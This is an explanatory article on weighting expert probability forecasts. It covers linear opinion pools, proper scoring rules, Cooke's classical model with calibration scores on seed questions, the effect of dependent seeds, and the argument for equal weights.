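# Weighting experts by their past accuracy, and the limits of track records

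## What a linear pool is and how forecasts are scored

People who need a probability for an uncertain event often ask several experts, who seldom agree. The usual way to combine their forecasts is to average them. A linear pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, in which no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, called linear pooling "by far the most popular method" for combining such forecasts. An obvious way to set the weights is to give larger ones to experts who were more accurate in the past. This requires a track record, meaning an expert's past forecasts and the outcomes needed to score them. It also requires some confidence that past accuracy is a guide to accuracy on the next question, and researchers disagree about how much confidence is justified.

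In symbols, if expert i gives the probability pᵢ and has the weight wᵢ, the pool is

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

Suppose experts A, B and C give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 that a bill will pass this year. With equal weights, the pool is 0.60. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.70. With a weight of 1 for A and 0 for the others, it is 0.9, so following a single expert is an extreme case of a linear pool.

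Many questions are about a quantity instead of a yes or no. Each expert then gives a whole distribution, where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that the quantity will be x or less. The pool averages these in the same way, with F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x) at every x, so the experts' disagreement stays visible. If one expert is nearly sure that a project will take about 10 months and another is nearly sure of about 20, the equal pool puts half its probability near 10, half near 20 and almost none at 15. Averaging the experts' quantiles (their medians, their 95% points and so on) would put nearly all the probability around 15. Quantile averaging usually gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) treats it as the popular alternative.

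Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that if weights vary from event to event, for example to give an expert more weight on the events she knows best, the pooled numbers may not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win. One expert gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the analyst uses only the first expert's forecast for the first candidate and only the second expert's for the second, the pooled numbers are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 1.4. Each expert therefore needs the same weight on all logically connected questions, though her weight can differ between unconnected ones.

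Dietrich and List doubt that a linear pool is the right average when the aim is to find the truth rather than to represent a group fairly. They argue that geometric averaging, or multiplying the probabilities, makes better use of the information behind the opinions. Their objection would apply even if the weights were perfect, but most of the dispute over track records assumes a linear pool.

### Scoring a forecast

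The most common measure of accuracy for yes/no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, and one who is certain of the wrong answer scores 1. The score for a set of questions is the mean of these squared differences (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). Brier's original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), adds the squared errors for both outcomes, such as "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.

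| | Probability | Score if the bill passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Expert B | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Expert C | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mean of the three scores | | 0.247 | 0.447 |
| Equal pool | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Pool with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The unequal weights look like a good choice if the bill passes and a bad one if it fails, even though the experts are the same either way.

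Squaring may seem arbitrary, but it has a property that matters a great deal here. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report is worse in expectation. For the Brier score this takes one line. Someone who believes q and reports p expects to score

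q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is smallest when p = q.

The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she says 0.7 and only 0.30 if she says 1. Setting weights by plain distance would therefore give influence to people who exaggerate. Brier had this sort of problem in mind when he complained that verification schemes led weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". Under his score, he wrote, a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to back them would be "fooling nobody but himself".

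A common counterpart for forecasts of whole distributions is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It integrates, over every x, the Brier score of the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or less. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the CRPS to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and classes it as strictly proper.

A proper scoring rule ensures honest forecasts only from experts who care solely about their expected score. In *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, Carvalho and Larson (2012) repeat an earlier warning that experts with a reputation to protect may stay close to the consensus they expect, while experts trying to build a reputation may overstate whatever they think the consensus will understate.

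### Why a pool beats its average member

In the table, the equal pool has a better score than the mean of the three experts' scores, whichever way the vote goes. This is no accident. The squared error is a convex function of the forecast: its graph bends upwards, so a straight line between two points on it lies above the curve. The score of an average is therefore never worse than the average of the scores. The algebra also gives the size of the gap. Write y for the outcome and split each expert's error into her distance from the pool and the pool's distance from the outcome. When these are squared and averaged the cross term vanishes, because weighted deviations from a weighted mean sum to zero, which leaves

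Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = (p − y)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)².

The left side is the weighted average of the members' scores. The right side is the pool's score plus a measure of how much the members disagree. With equal weights, the disagreement among A, B and C is 0.087. This is the gap between the average score and the pool's score whether the bill passes (0.247 and 0.160) or fails (0.447 and 0.360). Krüger proves that the same identity holds for a large family of scores that includes the CRPS, and that the gap does not depend on the outcome. The logarithmic score (minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened) is outside that family. Because it is convex, the pool still can't do worse than the members' average, but the size of the gain varies with the outcome.

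The guarantee compares the pool with the average member, and the best member can do much better. If the bill passes, the equal pool scores 0.16, which is worse than A's 0.01 and B's 0.09 and better only than C's score. But nobody knew beforehand that A was the one to follow.

The guarantee holds for any weights, even bad ones. If C, who did worst, gets a weight of 0.8 and the others get 0.1 each, the pool falls to 0.32 and scores 0.46 when the bill passes. That is a very poor score, but it still beats 0.52, the average of the members' scores under the same weights. Beating that average is therefore no evidence that the weights were well chosen. A better test is to compare the pool with the equally weighted pool and with the best single expert.

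The identity also implies that, for a given average score, a pool does better when its members disagree more. An expert's own score therefore doesn't fully measure her value to a group.

### Calibration is not accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events to which she gives 70% happen. Calibration is desirable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, and her Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Another says 0.9 on a third of the days and 0 on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the days when she says 0.9 and on none of the others. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.03, and the difference is entirely due to her ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

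Brier made the same point with ten real forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so always saying 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. He added that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often they were close to 0 or 1. Statisticians call this quality sharpness or informativeness. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as a property of the forecasts alone, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and events, so a forecaster can be very informative and quite wrong.

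A forecaster can also be accurate without being perfectly calibrated. Suppose the better forecaster in the rainy town had been slightly too cautious, saying 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.05 instead of 0. She would no longer be calibrated, but her score would be about 0.035, still much better than that of the colleague who always says 0.3.

Pooling can improve accuracy while harming calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting proved that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. For example, suppose there are two independent clues, each favourable half the time, and the event happens in 90% of cases when both are favourable, 50% when one is, and 10% when neither is. Each of two forecasters sees a different clue, says 0.7 if it is favourable and 0.3 if not, and is calibrated. When both say 0.7, the pool is also 0.7, although the event then happens 90% of the time. The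 pool is underconfident because averaging the forecasts does not combine the evidence from the two clues. It is still more accurate than either forecaster, with an average score of 0.19 against 0.21. Ranjan and Gneiting propose recalibrating the pool afterwards, which in a case like this means moving its probabilities towards 0 or 1.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who always says 0.02 scores about 0.02, better than the skilled forecaster in the rainy town. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations. If experts answered different questions, ranking them by score may reflect the difficulty of their questions rather than their skill.

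All of these measures need the true outcome. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Calibration also needs outcomes, because it compares forecast probabilities with how often the events occurred. Carvalho and Larson observe that the outcome may not be available when someone has to combine the opinions. For forecasts about the future, it never is. Scores used as weights must therefore come from other questions, unless the analyst substitutes something else for the true outcome, such as the crowd's own average.

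### What the weights mean

The formula for a linear pool does not specify what the weights mean. *Allocating the weights in the linear opinion pool* (Genest and McConway, 1990) reviewed the interpretations available at the time, and later writers have added others. The interpretation relevant to track records treats a weight as a measure of past performance, but Carvalho and Larson warn that earlier successes are not necessarily good indicators of later ones.

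Other interpretations of the weights don't require a track record. In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, weights express the importance that experts assign to one another. Each expert repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, and under fairly mild conditions the group converges on a single view. Carvalho and Larson derive the weights from distance, so that each expert gives more weight to opinions closer to her own. In their example, three experts start at 0.9, 0.05 and 0.2 and end up agreeing on 0.3175, while a plain average would be 0.3833. The expert who started at 0.9 has less influence than she would in a plain average, although nobody has checked whether she was right.

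Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, found conditions under which applying Bayes' theorem to experts' opinions produces a linear pool. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, builds on this for the case of two peers. He shows that, on certain modelling assumptions, the weight given to a peer equals the peer's "truth-conduciveness", which is the probability that the peer would vote for a proposition if it is true, minus the probability that they would vote for it if it is false. A peer who would endorse 80% of truths and 30% of falsehoods gets a weight of 0.5. Philosophers had mostly taken the weight to express something like trust.

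What could count against a weight depends on what the weight means. No track record can refute equal weights if they express fairness among the members of a committee. But a weight can also be a prediction about who will be more accurate next time, which can turn out to be wrong. The main views compete over weights in this predictive sense.

Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their calibration and informativeness on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Defenders of equal weighting argue that a simple average is hard to beat because estimates of which experts are better are too unreliable. A third approach weights forecasters by their contribution, meaning how much better or worse the crowd's forecast is with them than without them. A fourth approach revises the weights after every outcome to keep regret low, where regret is the pool's total loss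 minus the total loss of the best single expert in hindsight.

The disagreement between these views is largely empirical. Performance weights always look good on the questions used to set them, so the test is whether they also outperform the alternatives on new questions. That depends on how much of a good record is luck and whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another. Where outcomes arrive late or never, there may be no record to use.

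## The case for weighting experts by a test on questions with known answers

People use expert judgments in place of missing measurements in safety cases, health budgets and flood plans. The argument for performance weighting is that experts' probabilities need checking, just as laboratory instruments do. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe structured expert judgment as a set of techniques for using expert judgments "as scientific data", and scientists do not accept data on the basis of the supplier's reputation.

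Experts differ widely in accuracy when tested on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications of the classical model were statistically accurate. Across those studies, the ratio of the best expert's calibration score to the worst expert's had a geometric mean of 890,000. Confidence is a poor guide for choosing among experts. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, scored 72 specialists on foodborne disease and found that those who gave narrower ranges tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.40.

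Cooke aims for what he calls rational consensus, in which the experts and the client agree in advance on how to combine the answers but need not agree on the answer itself. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, list his four conditions. Outsiders must be able to inspect every step (scrutability), the judgments must be tested against data (empirical control), the method must encourage experts to give their true opinions (neutrality), and nobody may prejudge an expert (fairness). Plain equal weighting fails empirical control because it does not test the experts.

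### From quantiles to a calibration score

The analyst starts by collecting seed questions, ideally from the same field as the target questions. Hanea and Nane imagine experts who meet in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. Figures for 2015–2018 that the World Health Organization (WHO) will publish in December 2019 make good seeds, because the experts can't look them up and the analyst will soon have them. Old data from a related field are a last resort, since the method assumes that performance on the seeds predicts performance on the targets.

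Nobody expects the experts to know the answers, so for each question an expert gives three numbers, her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it lies above the highest. The three numbers divide the scale into four bins, to which she has given probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Some studies use five quantiles and six bins instead.

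If her probabilities are right, about 5% of the true values will fall in her lowest bin over many seeds, about 45% in the next, and so on. The analyst counts how many of the N true values fell in each bin and compares the observed shares s₁ to s₄ with the stated probabilities p₁ to p₄:

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

T is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are independent of one another, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Her calibration score is the p-value from this distribution, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least as large as hers.

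Take ten seeds with one true value in the lowest bin, four in each of the middle bins and one in the highest. The shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so

T = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × (0.1386 − 0.0942) = 0.89,

which gives a calibration score of 0.83. With counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3,

T = 20 × [0.6 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × (1.0751 − 0.3244) = 15.0,

and the score falls to 0.0018.

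| True values in each bin (ten seeds) | T | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

The best possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true value in each outer bin. Hanea and Nane note that a perfect score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. An expert whose ranges catch every true value scores only 0.55, so very wide ranges don't earn the best score. The score falls quickly as surprises (true values outside the 5–95% range) increase. Going from two surprises to four divides it by about 8, and going from four to six by more than 50.

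### From two scores to a weight

An expert could be well calibrated and still say very little, as the forecaster did who gave a 30% chance of rain every morning. The classical model therefore also scores informativeness. The analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, including the true value if it is known, and extends it by 10% at each end. Within each of her bins, the expert's probability counts as evenly spread. If bin k takes up a share rₖ of the whole range, her information score for the question is

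I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

and her overall information score is the average over the questions. It measures how far her distribution is from a flat one. On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives this as a rule of thumb: doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles. The rule isn't exact for lopsided distributions. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, despite the wide range, because nearly half the probability lies between 15 and 17.

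An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. Suppose the expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 has an information score of 0.5, and the one with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 has an information score of 2.0. The products of their scores are 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.414 and 0.0018 × 2.0 = 0.0036. The first expert gets 0.414/0.4176, or about 99% of the weight, although the second is four times as informative. The second would need an information score of about 230 to get equal weight. Hanea and Nane plotted the information scores of 322 real experts, which ranged from 0.25 to 3.81.

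Cooke intended calibration to dominate in this way. Anyone can get a high information score by writing down three numbers close together, but a narrow range that misses the truth would mislead someone planning a sea wall. Within a panel, information scores usually vary by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Informativeness therefore decides the weights only among experts with similar calibration.

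Finally, experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. To choose the cut-off, the analyst pools all the experts, then drops the one with the worst calibration and pools the rest, repeating this until only the best is left. The analyst scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the pool with the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke writes that this usually leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The alternatives he describes are a fixed cut-off, typically 0.05 or 0.01, and no cut-off at all, which gives the "non-optimised" weights.

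A study of Asian carp in Lake Erie used eleven experts and fifteen seed questions, and its optimised weights gave all the weight to one expert. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists that expert's calibration score as 0.76 and the product of the two scores as 0.651. Two other experts had slightly higher products, 0.680 and 0.668, but lower calibration. Because the search removes experts in order of calibration, lowest first, it never tested a pool that included either of them without the first expert.

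Cooke wants an expert's influence to depend on her own performance, under a rule that rewards honest answers. He rejects the simpler method of searching for whatever weights give the pool the best score, because those weights bear little relation to how well each expert did and because experts could distort their answers to influence the result.

Experts with zero weight still affect the result, because their answers help to set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a 2013 panel on ice sheets in which only two experts had positive weight. Removing an expert with zero weight cut the pool's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. Hanea and Nane take this as proof that an expert with zero weight can still be valuable. It also means that the pool's score can depend heavily on someone whose opinion supposedly doesn't count.

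So far each expert has had the same weight on every question, called a global weight. Item weights instead vary by question, because they use the expert's information score on that question rather than her average. Two experts with equal calibration and equal average information have global weights of 50% each, but if their information scores on one question are 1.5 and 0.5, their item weights on that question are 75% and 25%. Experts can thus reduce their own weight by giving wide ranges where they know little. This works only if they are good at judging what they know, and Cooke cites anecdotal evidence that trained experts are better at this. Item weights gave a higher combined score than global weights in 14 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined in 2017. They also carry the risk that Dietrich and List identified, which is that pooled probabilities can be inconsistent with each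 other when weights differ between logically connected questions.

### Foodborne disease and melting ice

Between 2013 and 2014 the WHO used the classical model to estimate how much disease comes from food, and from which foods. The 72 experts worked in 134 overlapping panels. Their seed questions included the reported rate of campylobacter infection in the European Union. Only four experts had a calibration score above 0.05.

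Equal weighting corrected much of this. Overconfident experts miss in different directions, so the average of their distributions is wide enough to include the true values, and Aspinall and colleagues found that the equal pools had acceptable calibration. But the equal pools were much vaguer, with an average information score of 0.51, compared with 1.56 for individual experts. Performance weighting raised the pools' average to 1.14, which by Cooke's rule of thumb means ranges about half as wide as with equal weighting, but it lost some calibration. Only one of the 112 distinct panels had a performance-weighted pool with a calibration score below 0.045.

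Performance weights had the higher combined score in only 69% of the panels, compared with 97% of 33 earlier studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the difference to the compromises of a worldwide project, in which they could not interview people face to face and none of the experts or interviewers had used the method before. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a companion paper, gives 62% instead of 69%. The WHO researchers still chose performance weights, on the grounds that calibration remained acceptable and the answers were more informative.

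For ice sheets the weights mattered more. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, estimated how much melting ice would raise the sea by 2100. With 5 °C of warming, their median was 51 cm and their 95th percentile was 178 cm. A later reanalysis, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, found that equal weights gave a much wider distribution for the same scenario. Performance weighting still left great uncertainty about 2300, for which Resources' *iceman cometh* reports a 90% range from a fall of 9 cm to a rise of 9.7 metres.

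Cooke has published the scores of equal and performance-weighted pools on the seeds of 58 studies. These are five of them:

| Study | Equal: calibration | Equal: information | Performance: calibration | Performance: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets (2018 panel) | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Foodborne disease, Ethiopia | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.74 |
| Foodborne disease, Burkina Faso | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.14 |
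| Foodborne disease, Rwanda | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Political violence | 0.44 | 1.05 | 0.13 | 1.82 |

In the ice-sheet panel, performance weighting improved both scores. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* reports that no expert in the three African panels reached a calibration score of 0.05, while the weighted pools scored between 0.4 and 0.7. The equal pools scored between 0.29 and 0.47, so most of the gain in calibration came from pooling. The weights helped mainly by making the answers more than twice as informative.

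Political violence is an exception. The equal pool has the higher combined score, even though the analyst chose the cut-off to give the performance-weighted pool the best possible score on the same seeds. This can happen because the search covers only weights based on the experts' scores, which exclude equal weights. Across all 58 studies, performance weights did better than equal weights on calibration in 45, on information in 56 and on the product of the two in 53. Because the same seeds set the weights, doing better on them is a minimum requirement for the method. The cross-validation studies, which hold some seeds back, are a harder test.

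### A p-value as a measure of skill

The calibration score is an odd basis for deciding how much influence an expert gets. It is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have counts at least as bad as hers, which is not a measure of how good she is. Winkler (2015), in *Equal Versus Differential Weighting in Combining Forecasts*, cites a 1987 paper by the statistician James Berger whose title calls p-values and evidence irreconcilable. Using a p-value to set weights causes two problems for the classical model.

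Luck alone can give equally good experts very different scores. With many independent seed questions, the p-value of a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Two such experts could easily score 0.9 and 0.1, and if they were equally informative, one would get nine times the weight of the other.

In a stranger example from Hanea and Nane, two experts give the same 5% and 95% quantiles for all ten seeds, and their medians differ on only four. On those four, one expert's median is exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so her counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1, and her calibration score is 0.39. The other expert, whose medians missed on those four, has counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 and scores 0.83. If their information scores were equal, the expert who was exactly right four times would get 32% of the weight and the other 68%.

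The score also depends on the number of seeds, even when the experts' error rates stay the same. If both experts in the worked example answered 20 seeds instead of 10, with the same shares in each bin, the better expert's score would fall from 0.83 to 0.62 and the other's from 0.0018 to about 0.0000014. Their ratio would rise from about 460 to about 450,000, although neither expert had become better or worse. There would only be more evidence that the second is miscalibrated. A weight should depend on the size of an expert's errors, but the p-value also depends on the amount of evidence for them.

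Cooke replies that he uses the language of hypothesis testing but doesn't test hypotheses or "reject" experts. The p-value measures how well the data support the hypothesis that an expert's probabilities are accurate. He accepts that ten seeds can identify only large differences between experts, but most panels contain large differences. Everyone on a panel normally answers the same seeds. When some experts answer fewer, the analyst uses the smallest number in the formula for everyone. In the carp study, one expert answered only 11 of the 15 seeds, so the analysts scored the whole panel as if there had been 11.

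This is a good reason to use the score to separate experts at 0.5 from experts at 0.0001, but not to divide weight among the good ones. Hanea and Nane, who support the method, advise treating any score above a threshold such as 0.05 as good and reading little into finer differences. But the weights depend heavily on those differences. Taking the advice literally would mean using calibration as a pass mark and finding some other way to divide the weight among the experts who passed.

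### Scoring question by question

The obvious alternative is to give each expert a proper score on every seed question, such as the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and add up the results. Such a score reflects how far off an expert was and encourages honest answers on each question.

Cooke objects that rewarding honesty is not the same as rewarding quality. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Her Brier score is 0.25 on every toss, whichever way it lands, so her total is the same after 100 heads as after 50. Yet after 100 heads she would fail any calibration test. A total score therefore can't certify an expert on its own. The objection is weaker against using scores to compare experts, since after 100 heads a colleague who had said 90% each time would have scored 0.01 per toss, much better than her 0.25.

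In another of his examples, two weather forecasters announce the same probabilities on the same number of days. One is perfectly calibrated, and the other is badly miscalibrated but has the better quadratic score. In a simple case of this kind, both forecasters say 40% on 500 days and 60% on 500 others. For the calibrated forecaster, it rains on 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, and her mean Brier score is 0.24 (lower is better). For the other, it never rains when he says 40% and always rains when he says 60%, so he scores 0.16. His probabilities are badly wrong, but they separate every wet day from every dry one. When two forecasters announce the same probabilities equally often, a miscalibrated one can get a better score than a calibrated one only if he is, on balance, too cautious. Many clients would prefer him and adjust his numbers. Cooke's verdict makes sense for a client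 who has to take the stated probabilities at face value, for example because they go straight into a risk model.

His example for the CRPS is harder to dismiss. Suppose the true value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert spreads her probability evenly between 0 and 0.7, ruling out 30% of the possible values. Another spreads his evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, ruling out 60%. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.197. An expert who gives the correct distribution still does best, with 0.167, as a proper score guarantees. But that guarantee doesn't determine how to rank two experts who are both wrong. Under the CRPS, the second expert's narrower range makes up for his extra surprises, which is a bad trade-off when estimating rare disasters.

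CRPS scores are also hard to add up because each is in the units of the quantity being estimated, and one study may ask about both bacterial counts and nitrogen concentrations. Colson and Cooke ask how anyone should add an error of 10⁹ colony-forming units to one of 25 micrograms per litre. In a plain sum, the question with the largest numbers would dominate the total. Counting bins avoids this problem because the counts don't depend on units, but it ignores how large each surprise was.

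Critics also complain that the calibration score is not proper. Cooke answers that the product of calibration and information, together with the cut-off, is proper in the long run: an expert maximises her expected score only if the four bin probabilities match her beliefs. But this guarantee applies to her average probabilities over the whole set of questions, so she could score well on calibration without answering any question honestly. On ten questions, she could give one range that is certainly too high, one that is certainly too low, four medians that are certainly too high and four that are certainly too low, with outer quantiles wide enough to catch the true values for those last eight. She would be sure of bin counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and hence of a calibration score of 0.83. The formula does not prevent this, but supervision would, because studies record the experts' reasoning and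 she would have trouble explaining her answers.

### The choice of seeds

With ten or fifteen seeds, a different selection could produce different weights. Cooke originally advised using eight to ten, and Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. The standard check is to leave out each seed in turn and recompute the weights. In the carp study, the same expert kept all the weight whichever seed the analysts left out.

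That is reassuring only if the seeds are separate pieces of evidence. Fourteen of the fifteen seeds in the carp study were about fish in Lake Erie, and ten of those were about what the fish ate. An unusual event in the lake that year could have affected many of the answers, and removing one seed would not have revealed the problem.

*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) studies this problem. Suppose ten seeds ask for last year's economic growth in ten countries, and there was a worldwide recession. An expert may have been right to give such low growth a 5% chance in each country. But recessions spread, so all ten true values may fall in her lowest bin together. The formula counts these as ten independent failures and gives her a calibration score of less than one in a trillion.

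To measure the effect, Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many scored below 0.05. If the score is a valid p-value, about 5% should.

| Number of seeds | Below 0.05, independent seeds | Below 0.05, strongly dependent seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 39.1% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 68.4% |

The 68% figure is for 100 seeds, far more than real studies use. With the usual 10 to 20, the strongest dependence that Calleo simulated produces false alarms for between a seventh and a quarter of calibrated experts, still three to five times the nominal rate. Adding seeds raises the false alarm rate because the formula treats each one as new evidence, when it mostly repeats the evidence from the others. In the most extreme case, 100 seeds carried about as much information as 13 independent ones.

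The simplest correction is to replace N in the formula with this effective number of seeds. Software for the classical model already has a setting for this, called "calibration power", but nobody had given a statistical reason for choosing one value over another. Calleo's method estimates the value from the data. In one simulation with strongly dependent seeds, however, the corrected score caught 56% of the miscalibrated experts, compared with 76% for the original score.

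Calleo then reanalysed 45 published studies with 453 experts. The original score puts 75% of the experts below 0.05. If the seeds were equivalent to only half as many independent questions, the share would fall to 53%. The weights change less, because the correction usually leaves the best one or two experts in place. If the number of seeds overstates the evidence by a quarter, more than 5% of the total weight moves in 29% of the studies. If it overstates the evidence by a factor of two, that much weight moves in 44% of the studies, and the expert with the most weight changes in 9%. These calculations are hypothetical, since the degree of dependence in most of the studies is unknown.

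Calleo could estimate how many independent questions the seeds were equivalent to in three studies, because those seeds asked about the same kinds of quantity in different regions and periods. The 21 seeds in the political violence study were equivalent to about 11 independent ones, the 18 in a study of terrorism and conflict to about 13, and the 20 in a study of oil and economic growth to about 11. The estimates depend on assumptions about how far a shock spreads, and for political violence they range from 8 to 15.

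In the oil study, the original weights gave everything to one expert, with a calibration score of 0.011. The correction raised the score to 0.107 and gave a second expert 16.5% of the weight. It was not enough for the political violence panel. All 15 experts who had answered every seed question scored below 0.001, and the optimised weights gave 98% to the highest scorer. After the correction that expert still had 85%, with a calibration score of 0.047. In Cooke's table, equal weighting of this panel scored 0.44. Hanea and Nane suggest that when every expert is poorly calibrated, equal weighting is likely to be much better than tuning the calibration power.

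Concentrating the weight may be a mistake even in better panels. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 seed questions, then scored the pooled forecasts on 40 new questions with a proper score for quantiles. Optimised weights, which in effect relied on one or two experts, had losses between 6% lower and 1% higher than those of equal weights. Removing the cut-off spread the weight over the equivalent of three to five experts, and losses were 14% to 19% lower than with equal weights. Correcting for dependence did not improve the forecasts, and in some cases made them slightly worse. The original score penalises all experts too heavily, but in these panels the penalty fell mostly on experts who deserved low weights.

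These panels were designed to contain several good experts, which favours spreading the weight, and real panels may not. But the simulation separates the effects of two steps that are usually combined. Giving less weight to experts with poor scores helped a great deal, but then discarding almost everyone lost most of that benefit. However, Cooke's proof that the method rewards honesty in the long run requires the cut-off. An analyst who drops it may get better forecasts, but can no longer promise the experts that honest answers will earn them the highest expected score.

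## The case for giving every expert the same weight

Defenders of equal weighting can accept that some experts are better than others, but they argue that a track record is usually too short to show how much better. Weights calculated from it therefore partly reflect luck, which adds error to the combined judgment. Equal weights avoid this estimation error, but they are usually wrong too. The case for them depends on which error reduces accuracy more.

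### The best weight for two experts

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969, in *The Combination of Forecasts*, where they combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. Suppose two experts estimate a quantity and neither is biased, so that their errors average zero. The errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ. If the first expert gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the pool's mean squared error is

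w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight for the first expert:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the errors are uncorrelated, this is σ₂²/(σ₁² + σ₂²), so each expert's weight is inversely proportional to her mean squared error.

Correlation between experts' errors can push the best weight below 0 or above 1. If the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.9, the first expert's weight is 1.29 and the second's is −0.29. The second weight is negative because the experts mostly make the same mistakes and the second makes bigger ones. When their forecasts differ, the truth tends to lie beyond the first expert's forecast, on the side away from the second's. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) note in *The forecast combination puzzle* that this happens when the correlation exceeds the ratio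 of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.83 here. A linear pool does not allow negative weights, so the best it can do here is follow the first expert alone.

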